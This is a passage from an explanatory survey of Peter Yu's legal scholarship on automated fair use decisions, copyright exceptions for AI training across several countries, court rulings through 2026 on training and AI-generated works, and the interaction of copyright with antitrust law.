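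Under self-determination, the system does not have to follow earlier human decisions. Its programmers give it copyright's goal of promoting creativity, and it determines which uses serve that goal. It might allow the critic four minutes of the film because it predicts that longer extracts lead to more new work, even if a court would refuse. Yu admits that this fits badly with a legal system based on precedent, but thinks some decisions that look odd at first could prove better than human ones. That would be hard to show, because no test can confirm that a copyright decision made society more creative in the way a laboratory test can confirm a cancer diagnosis.

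### The law–machine interface

With any of these methods, someone still has to decide how to divide legal decisions between people and machines, and what force the machines' decisions will have. Yu calls this the law–machine interface.

For the video essay, software could measure the clip and a person could judge its purpose and whether it took the heart of the film. Yu would also have software assess much of the fourth factor, market harm, because computers already predict share prices. That comparison is generous, because people can soon check a share price prediction against the market, but nobody can observe how many tickets the thriller would have sold without the essay.

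When human and automated decisions conflict, one must prevail. Yu illustrated this with two features of modern cars. A driver can overrule automatic lane correction by holding the wheel, but automatic emergency braking overrules the driver. He expected human decisions to prevail in most cases for the foreseeable future, and saw advantages in letting judges make the final decision on fair use. A judge would then have to work out whether a surprising result was wrong or only unfamiliar.

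Human control can also weaken without anyone choosing to give it up. Copyright owners once had people check demands to remove material from websites, but computers now send many of these demands with little or no review. There are too many for people to check, and owners are seldom penalized for mistaken ones.

The legal effect of the software's approval matters most to the critic. If the approval has the force of law, the essay infringes copyright only once a court overturns the approval. If it has no legal force, the critic is liable from the day of the upload, although a judge may reduce the damages because the critic relied on the approval in good faith. Yu describes a middle course in which the critic might have to give up any profit from the essay but would owe nothing more. He thought this would particularly help non-commercial users, who often have little money.

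Someone must also decide how many errors are acceptable. Elkin-Koren suggested that courts might do this, but Yu preferred the legislature, which can question technologists and set up a process for certifying algorithms. He wanted a neutral and representative body to supervise their development, so that industry lobbyists could not capture it. He also wanted several approved systems to compete, as he had in his article on the algorithmic divide. But if one system approved a critic's essay and another refused it, the critic would not know which to rely on.

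Both fair use articles mention Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best players of the board game Go. Yu saw no evidence that either could transfer its skill to intellectual property law, and noted that Watson had done poorly in health care.

That comparison is now out of date. Given the statute and a transcript of the video essay, the language models behind current chatbots can write an analysis of all four factors in seconds. They also make translation and approximation harder to tell apart, because a model that learned from examples can still produce an answer organized factor by factor. The stated reasons may not be what produced the answer, so a judge could not safely review the decision by reading them alone.

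Felten's doubt that software could attempt such an analysis is now much less convincing. Burk's warning still applies, because a critic can now ask a chatbot about a clip before editing the essay and shorten the clip to suit the answer, without any court ever seeing the longer version.

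## Copyright and generative AI: training, outputs and competition

In July 2023 Yu spoke at a US Copyright Office webinar on AI and international copyright. He was interviewed that October in Texas A&M University's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Questions On Intellectual Property And Ownership* (2023). George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and other novelists had just sued OpenAI for training its models on their books. Yu thought training was unlikely to infringe copyright under current law, especially if the system kept no copy of a book afterward. He saw much wider disagreement about systems whose output closely resembles a particular book. He also expected authors to disagree about licensing. Some would refuse at any price, some would want a share of the revenue, and others would give their work away to help research.

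In 2025 Yu published three long articles on copyright and generative AI. He and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, wrote the article on AI training. He and Daryl Lim of Penn State wrote the one on competition, and Yu alone wrote the third, on works that AI systems produce.

### Training without permission

A training exception to copyright lets developers copy protected works without permission to train AI models, under stated conditions. In *The Globalization of Copyright Exceptions for AI Training*, Sag and Yu (2025) surveyed the United States, Israel, Japan, Britain, the European Union, Singapore, China and the United Arab Emirates. They argued that countries with very different legal traditions were settling into an "equilibrium" in which the law allows unlicensed training in some circumstances but not all.

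The rules still differ on practical points, such as whether commercial developers qualify and whether owners can opt out.

| Place | Basis for unlicensed training | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use | Courts weigh four factors in each case |
| Israel | Fair use, according to a 2022 Justice Ministry opinion | Exceptional cases may still infringe |
| Japan | Broad exception passed in 2018 | The purpose must not be to enjoy the work itself |
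| Singapore | Exception for computational data analysis, passed in 2021 | The developer needs lawful access to the work |
| European Union | Two exceptions for text and data mining, passed in 2019 | Owners can opt out, except from scientific research |
| Britain | Exception passed in 2014 | Non-commercial research only |
| China | No specific exception | Regulations could add one |

Sag and Yu give three causes of the convergence. One is the rule, found in copyright law everywhere, that copyright protects expression and not ideas. When a developer copies a crime novel so that software can measure how its words relate to one another, nobody reads that copy for the plot. Lawyers call this nonexpressive use. Sag and Yu trace the concept to earlier disputes over search engines, which copy web pages to index them, and over reverse engineering, in which programmers copy software to learn how it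 works.

The argument is weaker when a model memorizes what it copies, because a model that can draw Snoopy on request, for example, has learned more than ideas. In *Copyright and AI Training*, Sag describes a "Snoopy problem" he had identified in 2023, the tendency of models to reproduce well-protected characters.

Competition over AI is another cause, because a government that forbids training may lose developers to countries that allow it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that American supporters of unlicensed training say the United States needs it to win a race with China. *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues from the Chinese side for a broad reading of fair use so that China does not hold itself back. Each side can cite the other, which creates political pressure even if copyright has little effect on where companies build their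 models.

Sag and Yu call the remaining cause a "race to the middle", meaning that countries reforming their law tend to avoid both a ban and complete freedom. Such compromises can fail, as in Britain, where the government preferred an exception with an opt-out, much like the European one. According to Stephens's *Copyright and AI Training*, only 3 percent of the 11,520 respondents to a consultation agreed. Copyright owners did not want the burden of opting out, and developers did not want to disclose what they had used. Consultation respondents are hardly typical of the public, but the government backed away from the plan in March 2026.

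Other studies of much the same laws find less agreement. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) calls the major approaches "fundamentally divergent". FAI's *Global Copyright Risks for AI Training* (2025), which compares the European Union, the United States, Japan and China, finds that they converge on the principle of an exception but diverge on how it should work. Rosati (2025), in *Copyright Exceptions and Fair Use Defences for AI Training*, notes that most countries have passed no new legislation.

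Much of this dispute is about how similar two laws must be before they count as converging. Britain and Japan both allow some training, but a company building a commercial chatbot could rely only on the Japanese exception. Sag and Yu have good grounds for saying that the debate has moved from whether to allow training to when. That observation is much more useful to a legislator looking for a model to copy than to a developer who wants to know whether a particular project is lawful.

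Copyright owners also object on treaty grounds. The Berne Convention and the TRIPS Agreement permit exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's interests. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in *Five Problems with Foreign Government AI Copyright Proposals* that permission to copy everything for any AI purpose is not a special case. The objection has some force against an exception as broad as Japan's, but less against one limited to non-commercial research.

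### American and Chinese law since the survey

Sag and Yu warned that American litigation could upset the equilibrium. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI developers, but on narrow grounds. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiff authors lost largely because they offered too little evidence of market harm. Both judges ruled on the records before them, so later cases will depend on their own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026).

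Yu's 2023 remark about retained copies holds up fairly well against *Bartz*, although he was referring to copies inside the AI system, and the copies that proved expensive were those the company kept on its own computers. He had not discussed how developers obtain books, which turned out to matter a great deal.

The Third Circuit, the first American appeals court to consider fair use in AI training, ruled against the developer on September 29, 2026. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, developed a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw headnotes, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Headnotes are short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions in Westlaw, its research service. The court held that copyright protected the headnotes and rejected Ross's fair use defense.

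Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licenses exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, also expects the ruling to apply well beyond Ross. But the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, and the facts support a narrower reading. Ross used one company's product to build a rival to it, while a chatbot trained on millions of books does not replace any one of them so directly.

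The licensing argument is the most likely to matter for chatbots, but it is partly circular because owners can charge for training only if developers need permission. A court that counts lost license fees as harm has already assumed much of what it has to decide. Sag and Yu had listed licensing deals among the factors that could disturb the equilibrium.

The ruling also bears on their argument about ideas and expression. Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court got "merger" wrong. Under this doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the words would protect the idea. A one-sentence summary of a legal rule is an obvious candidate for merger. Even if all countries accept that copyright does not protect ideas, they may disagree about which sentences are too close to an idea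 to be protected.

Other American courts do not have to follow the Third Circuit. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by CCIA, a technology industry association that considers training fair use, describes the combined lawsuits against OpenAI as the most important opportunity yet to resolve the question. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that American courts had still not settled it by November 5.

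In May 2025, the Copyright Office took a middle position, concluding that training is not automatically fair use and that each case needs all four factors, according to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026). That conclusion and the divided court rulings are close to Sag and Yu's formula, "some, but not all, circumstances". The formula still held in 2026, mainly because it rules out so little. Israel borrowed fair use from the United States but started from a more permissive presumption. According to S. Horowitz's *Copyrighted Works and Training AI Models*, its Justice Ministry considered most training lawful but left open the case of a system that learns from a few creators and then competes with them.

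China is the weakest example in the survey. Its Copyright Law lists permitted uses, such as private study and limited copying for teaching or research, and a 2020 amendment lets other laws and administrative regulations add to the list. PPC Land's *Global copyright laws converge to support AI training*, a summary of the article, presents the amendment only as a way China could create an exception. Hu Kaizhong, a Chinese intellectual property law scholar, argues that most training in China is not fair use. The statute supports his view well, since copying millions of works to train a commercial model doesn't fit comfortably within any of the listed uses.

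Chinese courts have been more tolerant of AI training than the statute is. In 2024, courts in Hangzhou held an AI platform liable because its users had trained and shared models that reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, but they took a more relaxed view of copying works for training. A developer in China may therefore be fairly safe in practice, but that safety depends on judges and regulators rather than on a training exception.

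### Works that AI systems produce

Yu saw countries agreeing about training but increasingly disagreeing about AI-generated works, which are text, images, music or other output with little or no human creative control. In *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Creation, and the Future Path of Copyright Law*, Yu (2025) wanted to predict what copyright law will become, since most scholars had written about what it is or should be. He began with two arguments for denying protection to these works, then considered whether the United States should match other countries.

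The constitutional argument starts from the clause that lets Congress give "authors" exclusive rights for a limited time. If only a human can be an author, Congress cannot use that clause to protect a picture that no human created. The incentive argument is that copyright exists to encourage people to create, and software produces work without encouragement. But the people who build and operate the software may still respond to incentives, although patents, subscriptions and copyright in the software itself already reward many of them.

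If other countries protect AI-generated works, American companies may ask Congress to harmonize US law with theirs. Yu found that Congress had sometimes matched foreign protection and sometimes declined to. In 1998 it lengthened copyright by twenty years, matching Europe's basic term, but it never adopted the special right in databases that Europe created in 1996. Foreign practice is therefore a poor guide to what Congress will do unless an American industry also wants the change.

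In the leading American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. A federal appeals court in Washington agreed in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because the appeals court relied on the statute and did not decide what the Constitution requires, Congress could try to change the rule. The constitutional argument that Yu examined would then be important.

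The Beijing Internet Court seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger copied it to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li's choice of prompts and settings reflected enough of his own judgment to make him the author. It ordered the blogger to apologize and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

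Both courts required a human author, but Thaler disclaimed any creative role while Li claimed one, so the two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The disagreement is over how much a person must do. In January 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office said that prompts alone generally do not give the user enough control over the result, so Li would probably have lost in the United States.

Yu had presented this problem in an undated set of slides, *Copyright, Artificial Intelligence and the Law-Machine Interface*. He compared three successive owners of an AI system: one who designed the algorithm, one who chose the training data, and one who bought the finished product. He also asked whether copyright law should change if people supplied only 10 or 20 percent of the creative input. Nobody can measure such a percentage, but the slides show why a single test for human authorship is hard to write.

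Later Chinese rulings have narrowed the contrast with the United States. In 2025 a court in Changshu protected a picture of a heart-shaped balloon whose maker had revised the prompts and edited the result. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because it found too little original human contribution. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claimant who could not produce records of how the picture was made.

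Yu gives American lawmakers three choices: keep the current approach, follow other countries, or work with them on common standards. He then describes four routes by which the United States could influence the law:

1. negotiating an international treaty;
2. using soft law, meaning guidelines and recommendations that do not bind governments;
3. holding a global dialogue that includes companies, creators and other groups as well as governments;
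4. agreeing on choice-of-law principles, which determine whose law applies when a dispute crosses borders.

A treaty would bind its members, but governments that have not settled their own rules are unlikely to sign one soon. Guidelines and dialogue are easier to start but can be ignored more easily. Choice-of-law principles seem more practical because they do not require countries to agree about authorship. If someone in Texas copied a picture made in Beijing, the court would use the principles to decide whether to apply Chinese or American law. The conflict between those laws would remain, though, because an American judge might be reluctant to enforce a right that American law denies.

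### Antitrust and AI developers

Copyright owners who lose on fair use might still hope that antitrust law, which prohibits abuse of market power, will help them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law along with the Justice Department, told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that training on protected work without the creator's consent might be unfair competition as well as infringement. It added that some conduct might be unfair even if copyright law allowed it.

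In an article published in May 2025, Lim and Yu opposed intervention so early in AI's development. They thought it could slow the industry, change long-standing antitrust principles, upset the balance inside copyright law and have unintended effects abroad. The large scale that worries antitrust officials also helps make AI developers successful. The officials were changing their outlook too. The Chicago School, which dominated American antitrust for decades, judges business conduct mainly by its effect on consumers. The Neo-Brandeisian School, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, is more suspicious of concentrated power as such.

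They also argued that copyright law already protects competition. Fair use and the freedom to use ideas let newcomers build on existing works. Under the first sale doctrine, someone who buys a book may resell it without asking the publisher. Compulsory licenses let anyone use certain works on terms set by law, as when a band records its own version of a published song. Under the doctrine of copyright misuse, a court can refuse to enforce a copyright that its owner is using to restrain competition.

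These are real safeguards, but they mostly limit the power of copyright owners and do little about an AI company that ties up the supply of computing power or signs exclusive data deals. Lim still wants antitrust law to address that conduct. In PYMNTS's *Generative AI Forces Copyright and Antitrust to Collide*, he said officials should act against conduct that shuts out rivals, such as exclusive cloud contracts, and not against size alone. He also warned that a company could receive conflicting orders if copyright law permitted its training but antitrust law punished it.

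Lim's article with Yu ends with a five-part strategy for reducing the tension between copyright and antitrust law. In the interview, Lim listed what appear to be the same five parts: regulatory clarity, compliance by design, institutional reform, policy realignment and empirical research. He would start with clarity, so that copyright law decides whether training infringes and antitrust law deals with exclusion. This division is sensible but hardest to apply when a company uses its market power to get copyrighted material on better terms.

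In his own work, Lim has put more weight on the risks. In *Polyphonic AI Regulation*, Lim (2026) describes a possible duopoly or oligopoly in the most capable models and calls for antitrust scrutiny at each layer of the industry, from chips to applications. He also gives reasons for caution, including that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model on second-tier chips. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) is more confident that partnerships between large platforms and AI developers are efficient, because one side supplies money and computing power and the other builds the models.

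People who want to restrain the largest technology companies disagree about whether copyright helps. Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2025) calls copyright protection a bulwark against Big Tech. Carrier and Slater (2025) largely share Lim and Yu's view that copyright's limits guard against monopoly and that weakening them would strengthen the biggest companies. The best reason to think so is that a company worth trillions of dollars can pay to license a library of books more easily than a startup can. Yu had wanted many competing AI systems since his article on the algorithmic divide, so his disagreement with the commission was about how to achieve that goal.

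In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos for AI. Brazil's competition authority has also pursued Google over its use of news content. A publisher that depends on Google for readers may feel unable to refuse when Google also wants its articles for AI-written answers. Lim and Yu's argument about a young industry is weak here because Google's power comes from search, which is long established. If the Commission can show that Google used that power to impose unfair terms or shut out rival AI developers, the case would fit Lim's own test, which looks at a company's conduct rather than its size.
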